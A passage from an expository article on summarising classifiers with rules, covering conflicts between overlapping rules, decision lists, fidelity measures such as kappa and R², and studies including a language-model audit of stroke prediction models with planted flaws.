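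Deferral can also deal with information loss in a rule summary. If the black box is the model being explained, deferring to it never causes a disagreement. With ten equal bins per feature, the rules for the sum model agree with it on 95% of inputs, but the reader can't tell which predictions are wrong. If the summary defers in the ten cells that the diagonal crosses, it gives no class for 10% of inputs and matches the model exactly on the rest. With two thresholds, the exclusive-or model needs no deferral. For parity on 20 features, a tree small enough to read would have to defer almost every case.

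## What happens when rules for different classes apply to the same case?

Suppose we summarize the clinic's model with two rules, "if blood pressure is above 140, high risk" and "if age is below 50, low risk". Each has a precision of 75%. Both apply to the 40-year-old with a pressure of 150, but they predict different classes. The rules conflict in this way for a quarter of the clinic's patients.

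Conflicts are hard to avoid when the classes overlap on every feature, because a good summary then needs rules about several features. A rule that tests only blood pressure applies at any age, so it conflicts with any age rule that predicts a different class, unless no case can meet both conditions.

### Why a list of rules has no fidelity of its own

A decision set is an unordered set of rules. Several of its rules may apply to the same case, and sometimes none does (*A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, 2021). In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) define the set's output for each case. If no rule applies, the output is a default class. If all the applicable rules predict the same class, the output is that class. Otherwise, it depends on a separate tie-breaking strategy. Without that strategy, the surrogate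 has no output for the conflicting cases, so we cannot compute its fidelity.

The choice of strategy usually affects fidelity, but it doesn't in the clinic's example because the model assigns high risk to exactly half of the conflicting cases. Suppose instead that rules A and B each cover 100 cases and share 30 of them. The model assigns 80 of rule A's cases to class 1 and 80 of rule B's cases to class 0. At least 10 of the shared cases must then be in class 1, because rule A covers only 20 cases in class 0. At most 20 can be in class 1, because rule B covers only 20 such cases. Since the number could be anywhere from 10 to 20, the rules' precisions aren't enough to determine which class to predict for the shared cases.

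Together the rules cover 170 cases. If *k* of the shared cases belong to class 1, then among the cases that only one rule covers, rule A is right on 80 − *k* and rule B on 50 + *k*. The total is 130 out of 140, whatever *k* is. Counting every conflict as a failure therefore gives a fidelity of 130/170, or 76%. Counting a case as a match if either rule gives the model's class raises this to 160/170, or 94%, because with two classes one of two conflicting rules is always right. Assigning all the shared cases to a single class gives a fidelity between 82% and 88%.

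The rules alone don't show which class the model assigns most often to the shared cases. Anyone with access to the model can check, but most methods settle conflicts without doing so. The table shows the results if 20 of the 30 shared cases belong to class 1.

| Way of settling conflicts | Prediction for the shared cases | Cases matched, out of 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A comes first | class 1 | 150 |
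| Rule B comes first | class 0 | 140 |
| The more precise rule decides | tie | depends on the tie-break |
| Add the class counts of both rules | tie | depends on the tie-break |
| Commonest class among all 170 cases | class 0 | 140 |
| Commonest class among the 30 shared cases | class 1 | 150 |

### Ordered lists and hidden rankings

A decision list puts the rules in order and uses the first one that applies. With a default class at the end, it always gives an answer, but each rule after the first applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers. If rule A comes first, rule B becomes "if B's condition holds and A's does not, class 0". It then decides only 70 cases, and its precision on them is between 86% and 100%, not the 80% stated for the rule as written.

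Many methods described as using unordered rules still rank those rules when they conflict. Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS, 2016) uses the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the class that the rule covers. DRS, the method in *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020), uses the most accurate rule. *Bern2Edge* (2026), which compiles neural networks for small devices, uses the rule with the highest precision on the training data, and a shallow decision tree for cases that no rule covers.

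Each of these methods is in effect a decision list sorted by score, but the reader doesn't see the order. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, give the example of a patient who is predicted to have flu because of a fever. If a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery from blood in the stool, the flu prediction also depends on the absence of blood, although the flu rule doesn't mention it.

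A rule's overall precision is also a poor guide to its precision on the cases it shares with another rule. If rule A were right on 81 cases instead of 80, it would outrank rule B and decide all 30 shared cases, even though as few as 11 of them might belong to class 1. Fixed priorities have a similar weakness. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) uses the term "soft shadowing" for a high-priority rule that usually prevails even when the evidence for the other rule is far stronger.

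Designers sometimes want a ranking that ignores the evidence. *EndoGov* (2026), a system that grades the risk of endometrial cancer, gives each of its 12 rules a priority and settles any remaining conflict in favor of the higher risk, because its designers consider missing a high-risk patient worse than overtreatment. This policy is reasonable for making decisions, but it would accurately describe another model only if that model also favored the higher risk in such cases.

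A weighted vote can reproduce any ranking of single-feature rules. The default class gets a weight of 1, the last rule 2, the rule before it 4, and so on, with a minus sign wherever the predicted class is 0. Each weight is larger in absolute value than all the later ones combined, so the first rule that applies determines whether the total is positive. The 75% limit for the exclusive-or model therefore also holds for decision lists of single-feature rules, whatever their order.

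### Pooling the rules that apply

One can also combine the conflicting rules instead of choosing between them. The unordered version of CN2, a rule learner from 1991, adds up the class counts of all the applicable rules. In the example, this gives a tie at 80 + 20 = 100 for each class. Every case that both rules cover counts twice in this sum. A weighted vote also combines the rules, but its weights can be fitted jointly to the model. Under either method, each rule only contributes to a total and no longer predicts a class by itself.

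*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) presents TURS, a method designed to keep each rule meaningful by itself. TURS calculates each rule's class proportions from all the cases the rule covers, including those it shares with other rules. When several rules apply to a case, TURS uses the class proportions among all the cases that at least one of them covers. The 2022 version treated a rule that lay wholly inside another as an exception and gave it precedence, but the 2024 version does not.

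In the example, between 80 and 90 of the 170 pooled cases belong to class 1, so TURS gives class 1 a probability between 47% and 53%. This near-even split correctly shows that the rules disagree. But if we need a single class, the pooled estimate favors the wrong one. When 20 of the 30 shared cases belong to class 1, only 80 of the 170 pooled cases do, so the estimate favors class 0. When only 10 of the shared cases belong to class 1, 90 of the pooled cases do, so it favors class 1. This reversal happens because the rules' precisions are fixed, so each additional class 1 case in the shared region means one fewer in the pool.

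Estimating the proportions in the shared region separately would avoid this error, but Yang and van Leeuwen give four reasons against it:

- It cuts the rules into separate pieces, as a decision list does.
- A rule's stated probabilities no longer hold everywhere its condition does.
- Shared regions are often small, so estimates from them are unreliable.
- A new case may satisfy a combination of rules that no training case satisfied.

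The last two reasons matter much less when we are describing a model, because we can generate as many inputs in the shared region as we like and run the model on them. Yang and van Leeuwen also prove that when the true probabilities are known, separate estimates are never worse on average than pooled ones, as measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Predicting the most common class in each cell also achieves the highest fidelity possible for a given set of rules. The remaining objection is readability, because the number of cells grows quickly with the number of rules.

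### Preventing conflicts altogether

Some methods try to prevent rules from overlapping. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), IDS aims for short, accurate rules that do not overlap, so that people can use each one independently. *Diverse Rule Sets* also argues for disjoint rules, because they make it clear which rule applies to a case.

The usual way to remove a conflict is to write the exception into one of the rules. In an example from *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, one rule predicts no date when there is a good show on television, and another predicts a date on warm weekends. They conflict on a warm weekend with a good show. Changing the second rule to "weekend and a bad show" removes the conflict.

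Single-feature rules cannot include such exceptions. If every combination of feature values is possible, a set of these rules is free of conflict only if they all test the same feature, or if they all predict the same class and the other class is the default. For example, if a class 1 rule tests blood pressure, every class 0 rule must test it too, and then every other class 1 rule must also test it to avoid conflict with the class 0 rules.

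Using rules for only one class can work fairly well. For example, the two rules with thresholds of 2/3 match the sum model on 83% of inputs. The explanation for a class 0 prediction is then that no rule applied, which Yang and van Leeuwen note can become complex when there are many rules.

Trying to minimize overlap may also reduce accuracy. Yang and van Leeuwen compared methods on 31 datasets, measuring AUC against the true labels. TURS had a higher AUC than DRS on 25 of the 27 datasets for which DRS produced results. It beat IDS on 29 of 30 and tied on the other. On *waveform*, for example, the AUC was 0.91 for TURS, 0.65 for DRS and 0.52 for IDS. DRS and IDS both penalize overlap, and Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that this restriction may be too severe.

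The comparison cannot isolate the effect of overlap, because the methods also differ in how they search for rules and in whether they produce probabilities. Some evidence suggests that IDS has other problems. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) tuned IDS's overlap penalties for accuracy and chose its complexity penalties with the test results already known, but IDS still wasn't competitive with other rule-set methods on most datasets.

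The success of TURS also doesn't show that conflict between rules is useful, because its training penalizes overlapping rules that give different probabilities. On eight of the 31 datasets, its rules did not overlap. When Yang and van Leeuwen used the estimate from a randomly chosen applicable rule instead of the pooled estimate, the AUC changed by less than 0.01. Most overlapping rules therefore agreed with one another. The main exceptions were *waveform*, *magic* and *drybeans*, where overlapping rules disagreed more but TURS still came within 0.013 of the best AUC.

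### How often rules conflict

Siala and colleagues say that two rules have a negative overlap if they have different outputs and some possible input satisfies both. Their definition excludes impossible inputs, such as an unemployed person with a salary above 50,000. To find these overlaps, they use a logic solver to check whether the conditions of each pair of rules with different outputs can hold at once.

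The rules tested came from two software packages. Orange, a general data-mining toolkit, produced an average of 175 rules per set, and about 50% of the pairs of rules with different outputs overlapped. For Boomer, which learns rules by boosting, 99% of such pairs overlapped. Boomer's rules output numerical scores and had 49 distinct outputs on average, so some of these pairs may support the same class by different amounts.

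Checking every pair of rules for overlap took an average of 76 seconds for an Orange rule set and less than a second for a Boomer one. These averages exclude 12 of 127 Orange sets and 16 of 180 Boomer sets, which exceeded a one-hour limit that also covered tests for redundant rules and conditions. Single-feature rules can be checked without a solver, because two rules about the same feature overlap if their intervals do, and rules about different features overlap unless a known constraint prevents it.

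Siala and colleagues also tested Anchor, a program that explains each prediction with a rule meant to be sufficient for it. They generated rules for four kinds of model on three datasets and found negative overlaps in all 12 combinations. The share of overlapping pairs ranged from 0.25% for a random forest predicting criminal reoffending to 9.38% for a logistic regression predicting loan defaults. The researchers suggest that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts. The loan data are an exception, since the neural network had both the lowest test accuracy and the smallest share of overlapping pairs.

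These are percentages of rule pairs, not of cases, and they include pairs that overlap only on inputs that never occur in practice. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, count conflicts only where there are data. They generate one rule for each case, then compare it with the rules for nearby cases. If two rules conflict, their method finds the threshold that best separates the cases both rules cover and adds it to the overly general rule as a condition.

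Across six datasets, this reduced their measure of contradiction by an average of 10.6%, while the F1 score changed by only 0.1%. They call the F1 score fidelity, but it compares the rules' combined predictions with the true labels rather than the model's outputs. It barely changed partly because a weighted vote was already resolving the contradictions, so good combined predictions are not evidence that the individual rules are consistent.

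The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which Bobek and Mozolewski compared rules extracted from a random forest with rules written by experts for the operating states of a coal-mining machine. They narrowed only the extracted rules. Contradiction fell by 69% and the F1 score rose by 15%. Narrowing brought the extracted rules closer to expert knowledge, but not necessarily to the random forest, whose classifications might really conflict with that knowledge.

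### Reading rules that add up

When a method adds or averages rules, a reader has to consider them together. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, examined this problem in three such methods (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) on one split of each of five datasets.

Some rules cover nearly the same cases but push the score in opposite directions. In a RuleFit model of crab data, two rules test the same three features at slightly different thresholds. Each covers 38 training cases, and they share 36 of them. One rule subtracts 1.23 from the score and the other adds 0.17, so together they lower the score of each shared case by 1.06. Someone who read only the second rule would wrongly conclude that these crabs score higher.

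Other rules are nested, with one covering a subset of another's cases. In the same crab model, seven rules about two features formed ten nested pairs. Many rules can also apply at once. RuleFit averaged 7 to 19 active rules per prediction, depending on the dataset, with a maximum of 35 for one crab. FIGS used up to 18 trees, all of which contribute to every prediction. All ten SIRUS rules also contribute to every prediction, because each has one output when its condition holds and another when it doesn't.

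Krishnamoorthy's concern is the work needed to trace a prediction, and the paper stresses that these patterns "are not mathematical errors". The analysis gives examples of opposed rules but does not report how common they are, and it included no tests with human readers.

Adding up the single-feature rules about each feature removes part of the problem. In one SIRUS model, the rule "blood-pressure stability below 1" contributes −0.091 and the rule "below 2" contributes +0.048, relative to their outputs when the conditions fail. Their sum is a step function that equals −0.043 below 1, +0.048 from 1 to 2, and 0 from 2 upward, although the rules look contradictory when listed separately. The crab rules are harder to simplify because each depends on three features.

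Krishnamoorthy proposes a stricter remedy that lets each original feature appear in only one tree. When the restriction also covers terms outside the trees, AUC falls by an average of 1.8 points. Different trees can still push a prediction in opposite directions, but not by testing the same feature.

### Is conflict a defect?

In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) regards an explanation consistent with different predictions as useless in practice, and mentions one that fitted both an approved and a declined loan. Siala and colleagues make the objection precise. If a rule applies to a case and has no negative overlap with any other rule, its condition alone guarantees the prediction, so a person can read the reason from the rule. With negative overlap, the condition may not guarantee the prediction, and finding a set of feature values that does can be computationally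 hard.

However, a vote of weak rules becomes accurate because the rules disagree. In the example with nine weak features, all nine rules agree on only about 4% of cases, yet their majority vote matches the linear model much more often than any single rule does. Siala and colleagues accept that Boomer uses overlap to build accurate classifiers, but object that its predictions become hard to explain.

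That complaint is weaker for weighted votes of single-feature rules, because it is easy to check whether a set of features guarantees a vote's prediction. But no single rule in a vote fully explains the prediction. The clinic's model predicts low risk for the 40-year-old because the patient's low age outweighs the high pressure, so it would be wrong to tell the patient that a pressure above 140 means high risk.

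## How closely have combined rules matched trained classifiers?

Once a rule summary specifies how its rules combine, it returns a class for every case, and we can compare its answers with the model's. Researchers make this comparison in many ways. *Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that propose or use automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but found no standard way of applying them. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each measure leaves out.

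### Measures of agreement

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the model give the same class. When one class is rare, even a useless surrogate can have high fidelity. Suppose a model predicts high risk for 5% of patients. A surrogate that predicts low risk for everyone has a fidelity of 95%. A second surrogate also predicts high risk for 5% of patients, and the model predicts high risk for half of those. This surrogate misses 2.5% of patients and wrongly includes another 2.5%, so its fidelity is also 95%, even though it identifies half of the model's high-risk patients.

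Cohen's kappa separates the two by correcting for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the surrogate assigned its classes at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The constant surrogate has *p*ₑ = 0.95 and κ = 0. The other surrogate has *p*ₑ = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ = 0.47.

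Kappa depends on how common each class is, so it is a poor way to compare datasets. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of the cases in each class, kappa is 0.80 when the classes are equally common and 0.43 when the model assigns class 1 to 5% of cases.

Per-class fidelity avoids this problem. It is the share of the cases the model puts in a given class that the surrogate also puts in that class. In this example it is 90% for both classes, however common each one is. But it doesn't measure how often the surrogate's assignments to a class match the model's. When the model puts 5% of cases in class 1, the surrogate puts 14% there, and only about a third of those assignments match the model's.

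A surrogate with high average fidelity can also match the model poorly in some regions, such as individual leaves of a surrogate tree. *ReasonX* defines fidelity for each leaf as the estimated probability that the model assigns the leaf's class to a case that reaches it.

Other measures compare scores instead of classes. Many classifiers produce a probability *p* for class 1, and researchers often convert it to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at a probability of 50%. If *s* is the model's log-odds for a case and *t* the surrogate's, then

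*R*² = 1 − Σ(*s* − *t*)² / Σ(*s* − mean of *s*)².

An *R*² of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than giving every case the model's average score. The mean absolute difference between *s* and *t* measures the mismatch in log-odds. A difference of 0.25 moves a probability of 50% to 56%.

Scores and classes can give very different impressions of the same surrogate. If a surrogate doubles all of the model's log-odds, every case stays on the same side of 50%, so fidelity is perfect. But *R*² is zero if the model's log-odds average zero. The opposite can also happen, because a small difference in score changes the class of a case near the threshold. If both scores are jointly normal, the surrogate is a least-squares fit and the threshold is at the mean, the share of cases on which the classes differ is

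arccos(√*R*²) / π.

An *R*² of 0.95 then leaves the surrogate and the model in disagreement on 7% of cases, and an *R*² of 0.99 on 3%.

### Why similar accuracy or AUC is not enough

Many studies report only how well the rules and the model each predict the true labels. With two classes, those accuracies limit the fidelity but rarely determine it. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of cases, the surrogate on a share *b*, and both on a share *q*. Both are wrong on 1 − *a* − *b* + *q*, and in those cases they must have chosen the same wrong class. Therefore

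agreement = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*q*.

The share *q* cannot exceed the smaller of the two accuracies, and it cannot be less than zero or less than *a* + *b* − 1. Substituting these limits gives

|*a* + *b* − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate may agree on every case or disagree on up to 40% of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68%. The minimum possible agreement rises with accuracy, from 30% when both are 65% accurate to 90% when both are 95% accurate. Accuracy is therefore least informative about fidelity when the true classes overlap so much that no classifier can predict them well.

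Two models can also have the same AUC and still disagree on many cases. For example, eight of the nine weak features from the earlier example can be split into two groups of four. A linear model that averages either group has an accuracy of 84% and an AUC of 0.92. Because the features are independent within each class, the two models' errors are independent too, and the models agree on only 73% of cases.

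Errors usually do coincide more than this, because two models trained on the same features face the same ambiguous cases. Even then, overlap hides disagreement. Let η(*x*) be the true probability of class 1 for an input *x*. If the model always predicts the more likely class, a surrogate that disagrees with it at *x* loses |2η(*x*) − 1| in expected accuracy. At η = 0.5 the loss is zero. The total loss is

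accuracy(*f*) − accuracy(*g*) = E[|2η(*x*) − 1| × 1{*g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)}],

where the last factor is 1 when the surrogate and the model disagree and 0 otherwise.

The sum model shows how small this loss can be. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. The sum model is then the best possible classifier, with an accuracy of 66.7%. The single rule "if *x*₁ is above 0.5, class 1" has an accuracy of 62.5%, only four points lower, yet it disagrees with the model on 25% of inputs. If the labels had no noise, the same rule would be 25 points less accurate than the model, which would make it clear that the rule is not a close copy.

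### Three boosted rules

*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool that describes a model with a weighted vote of single-feature threshold rules. The tool uses AdaBoost to fit the vote to the model's predictions. It builds 50 of these surrogates with increasing numbers of rules, so users can choose how much fidelity to give up for a shorter explanation. It also shows how much fidelity they lose by rounding the thresholds.

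The demonstration uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 699 samples and nine features. A vote of three rules gave the same class as the model on more than 97% of cases. Always predicting "benign" would agree with the model about two thirds of the time, since about that share of the samples is benign. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.93 for the three rules, a very good result for such a short summary.

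It is also close to the most favorable case for the method. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one learned curve per feature and can include some terms for pairs of features. Its score is therefore close to the kind of sum that a vote of single-feature rules can reproduce. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues chose it because it led to fewer rules than the other tree ensembles they tried. They also appear to have measured fidelity on the training cases, although three rules fitted to more than 500 cases are unlikely to overfit much.

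The tool also lets users adjust a rule's threshold. In the worked example, the user moves a threshold after seeing benign samples on the same side of it as malignant ones. The samples are colored by true diagnosis, not by the model's predictions, so this change can make the surrogate a better classifier but can also make it a worse description of the model.

### Sums of single-feature curves

Neural networks are a harder test because their outputs need not be a sum of single-feature effects. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained networks on five tabular datasets. They then used distillation, which trains a simple model on the outputs of a complex one, to fit a sum of single-feature functions to each network. One version builds these functions from small trees that each test a single feature, so the result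 is a weighted vote of a very large number of threshold rules. Another version uses smooth curves and gave similar results.

Three of the datasets involve classification. The table gives the tree version's results for networks with two layers of 512 units. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate's log-odds and the network's.

| Dataset | AUC of the network | AUC of the surrogate | Difference in log-odds |
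|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |
| Pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |

On the credit data, the surrogate closely matches the network's scores: a difference of 0.15 moves a probability from 50% to 54%. On *Magic*, a typical difference of 1.78 would move it from 50% to 86%, so a single-feature sum describes that network's scores poorly. The surrogate still ranks the cases well, with an AUC of 0.908.

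The pneumonia results show that a less faithful description can have a higher AUC. Tan and colleagues also built single-feature curves by averaging SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features. These curves had a slightly higher AUC than the distilled surrogate (0.823), meaning they were slightly better at predicting the patients' outcomes. But they were clearly worse at predicting the network's scores, with a difference from the network of 0.46 instead of 0.35.

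The two remaining datasets involve predicting a number. For bicycle rentals, the network's root-mean-square error was 0.38, but the surrogate differed from the network by 0.92, so it was further from the network than the network was from the true values. For loan scores, the network's error was 1.91 and the surrogate differed from the network by 1.74.

Interactions between features are the most likely cause of these gaps, because the curves are flexible enough to follow most effects of a single feature. Tan and colleagues tested this with artificial data and found that the surrogate differed from the large network by 0.08 when the true function was a sum of single-feature terms. When they added three interaction terms to the function and trained a new network, the difference rose to 0.35, although the network's own error rose only from 0.14 to 0.21.

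One of the added terms was the product *x*₁*x*₂, with both features spread evenly from −1 to 1. At any value of *x*₂, the product averages zero over the values of *x*₁, so it had no effect on the curve for *x*₂. Someone who looked only at the curves would not know that this interaction existed, or the one in the exclusive-or model.

Smaller networks were generally easier to match. With a single layer of eight units, the difference fell from 1.78 to 1.12 on *Magic* and also fell on every other dataset except the credit data. But a surrogate for a weaker network was often less accurate on the true labels, even when it followed the network more closely.

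Several experiments suggest that the curves describe the networks and not just the data. On the artificial data, the curves for a small, inaccurate network differed from the true ones. Tan and colleagues used such differences to predict where a network would make larger errors. For the large network, the error was 0.17 at the points they picked as difficult and 0.14 overall, a modest difference in the direction they predicted.

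In another experiment, they added 1 to the target in the rental data whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then trained a new network. The surrogate's curve for humidity showed a matching bump. They also trained a network on pneumonia data in which experts had grouped some measurements into ranges. Surrogates given only the ungrouped measurements recovered the boundaries of those ranges from the network's outputs.

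The curves also revealed an unexpected pattern in the credit data. Experts thought 16 features should push the score consistently in one direction, and the curves for 15 of them did. The exception was the time since a person last opened an account, where the score rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature for every case in the network itself, and the score rose for 70% of them. The surrogate's single curve reflected a real problem in the network, but it did not show that the other 30% of cases behaved differently.

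### Rules that combine several features

Boxes that bound several features at once can represent interactions between them. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that describes each class by a list of such boxes and predicts the class if a case falls in any of them. This combines single-feature tests non-linearly, because a case must pass every test in a box but needs to fall in only one box.

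The method starts with explanations of individual predictions. For each class, it does the following:

1. Collect the inputs to which the network assigns that class, and use an existing explanation method to find the features that matter for each one.
2. Find groups of features that matter together for at least 1% of these inputs. Discard a group if adding another feature would leave it applying to exactly the same inputs.
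3. For each remaining group, draw the smallest box around the inputs for which those features matter. If the box also contains too many inputs from other classes, use a decision tree to split it into smaller boxes.
4. Repeatedly choose the box that covers the most inputs not yet covered, until the list covers the class.

If a case falls in boxes for different classes, the most accurate box determines the prediction. The procedure runs with each of three explanation methods and keeps the rules that agree best with the network on the cases used to build them.

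Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 datasets to check that the results did not depend on the choice of network. They compared the rules with each network's predictions on separate test cases. Precision is the share of covered cases on which the rules match the network, while the F1 score also accounts for cases the rules miss. The table shows averages for eight of the datasets.

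| Dataset | Accuracy of the networks | Precision of the rules | F1 score of the rules | Number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| btsc (blood donation) | 81% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 4 |
| heloc (home loans) | 73% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 14 |
| abalone | 64% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 25 |
| spambase | 94% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 9 |
| ionosphere | 96% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 5 |
| wine | 100% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 4 |
| vehicle | 81% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 19 |
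| autouniv | 42% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 25 |

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the rules match it. The networks for blood donation and home loans often predict the wrong class, presumably because the true classes overlap, but short lists of boxes reproduce most of their predictions. The rules match the networks for *wine* and *ionosphere* less well, even though those networks make few or no errors. These results fit the earlier conclusion that overlap between the true classes does not by itself prevent rules from copying a network faithfully.

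The datasets also differ in other ways that affect the match. The method built its rules from only 36 cases for *wine* and 71 for *ionosphere*, compared with 1,975 for *heloc*. Blood donation has four features, while *ionosphere* has 34. On *autouniv*, the networks were right on only 42% of cases, and the rules failed too.

Low F1 scores are partly due to cases that no rule covers. Each box extends only as far as the cases used to draw it, so a new case can fall outside every box. On *diggle*, a dataset with nine classes, the rules had a precision of 0.99 but an F1 score of 0.85. Such rules are reliable where they apply but give no answer for other cases.

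Longer lists did not always match the networks better. Müller and colleagues compared their method with Anchor, which builds a rule for each prediction, and also ran Anchor with as many rules as maximum coverage required. On *heloc*, this raised Anchor's F1 score from 0.56 with 14 rules to 0.89 with 68, while their method's 14 boxes scored 0.86. On *spambase*, Anchor's 22 rules scored 0.76, while their method's nine boxes scored 0.87. A third method, CEGA, allowed at most three features per rule in these experiments. Its F1 scores on the seven two-class datasets ranged from 0.09 to 0.57, and Müller and colleagues attribute these low scores to rules that were too general.

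The choice of explanation method in the first step can change the final rules. For one blood-donation network, one method led to rules about the amount of blood given and the time since the last donation. Another led to rules that also used the time since the first donation. The two sets of rules had nearly the same F1 score for agreement with the network, so the score gave little reason to prefer either.

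### Close surrogates and planted flaws

A surrogate is most useful to an auditor if it reveals what is wrong with a model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, come closest to testing this. Using data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, they trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes from 25 measurements. The outcomes were death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave 32 models in all.

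The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. It was not told which models had flaws, and it could only submit invented patients and see the log-odds that the model returned. It audited each model three times. Each time, it had to write a surrogate as a sum of linear terms, products of two inputs, and hinge terms, which are zero up to a threshold and linear above it.

For comparison, an analyst designed a second surrogate, which a program then fitted. It had smooth curves for the continuous inputs, linear terms for the others and only two interactions, both chosen in advance. The table compares both surrogates with the models on patients who joined the trial later.

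| Kind of model | AUC of the unflawed models | *R*², language model | *R*², analyst | Mean difference in log-odds, language model | Mean difference in log-odds, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
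| Neural network | 0.789–0.791 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |

All eight unflawed models discriminate almost equally well, but some are harder to describe than others. The neural networks have nearly the same AUC as the logistic regressions, but on average the language model's surrogates differ from the neural networks 27 times as much as from the logistic regressions. Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be the hardest to describe.

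The analyst's surrogate is almost a pure sum of single-feature functions, but it reproduces most of the variation in the output of every kind of model. On these data, even the neural networks seem to have learned something close to such a sum. The study does not report how often the surrogate and the model predict the same class. Under the normal approximation given earlier, an *R*² of 0.941 would mean that they disagree on about 8% of patients if the threshold were at the mean.

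The surrogates needed many terms to match the classifiers this closely. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 26 of them products of two inputs, and the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read such a surrogate at a glance and that a shorter one would be less faithful.

The planted flaws were large. One kind lowered the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup containing 6% to 13% of the patients. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and a third added a step of 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The language model reported the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%).

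The language model listed problems separately from its surrogate, and Liu and Yang scored the list, so that figure does not show that the surrogates exposed the flaws. Finding the flaws did not require a surrogate either. A script that queried the models directly found all 24, although its authors knew which kinds of flaw to look for and had given it a list of the established risk factors.

There is good reason to think that a close surrogate can miss a serious flaw. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.3, and a surrogate matches them exactly except that it overlooks a shift of 1 for 8% of patients. Its mean squared error is 0.08, so

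*R*² = 1 − 0.08/1.3² = 0.953.

This is above 0.95, the threshold Liu and Yang set in advance for their average *R*². The surrogate would pass even though it would give one patient in twelve a seriously wrong score. The mean absolute difference across all patients would be only 0.08.

The analyst's surrogates provide some evidence of how closely combined rules can match a trained classifier. They had the same kinds of terms as the logistic regressions, so they could reproduce the unflawed ones almost perfectly. They had no term for a planted subgroup or an abrupt step, but their *R*² was still at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, flawed or not.

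A close surrogate also doesn't help if the auditor overlooks what it contains. The language model missed only one flaw, a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are), but missed it in all three audits. The flaw was in a logistic regression, the kind of model that the surrogates matched best. It was the smallest of the reversals, with an average effect of 0.29.

The opposite error was much more common. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance, which required an average effect of at least 0.25 for subgroups and steps. Most of the failed reports described real but small features of the models, such as the minor steps that tree-based models always contain. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that further checks could not find in the model.

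A faithful description also reproduces whatever the model learned from noise. The language model extracted 601 relationships from the eight unflawed models that were not established risk factors. Only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. So even if a description matches the model closely, it is weak evidence that the model's less familiar patterns are true of patients.

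### Comparing linear and non-linear combinations

None of these results isolates the effect of how the rules combine. That would require fitting a linear and a non-linear combination to the same rules and comparing both with the model. In the stroke study, the language model's surrogates included many more interactions than the analyst's and had a higher average *R*² (0.976 vs. 0.959). But they also had three times as many terms, so the interactions may not explain the better fit.

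*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of combining the same rules, but both were linear. Its method extracts the rules that occur most often in a random forest. Each rule splits the training cases into those that meet its condition and those that don't, and outputs the share of class 1 in the group that a new case falls into. In a model of survival on the Titanic, for instance, the rule about sex outputs 19% for men and 74% for women. SIRUS averages the outputs of all its rules.

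This average is a weighted vote in which each rule's weight is the gap between its two outputs. The weight depends only on how well the rule separates the classes by itself, so the weights can be poorly chosen when rules overlap. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, Bénard and colleagues replaced the average with a logistic regression, which fits all the weights together, and the AUC improved slightly. They kept the average because the fitted weights are harder to interpret and some can be negative.

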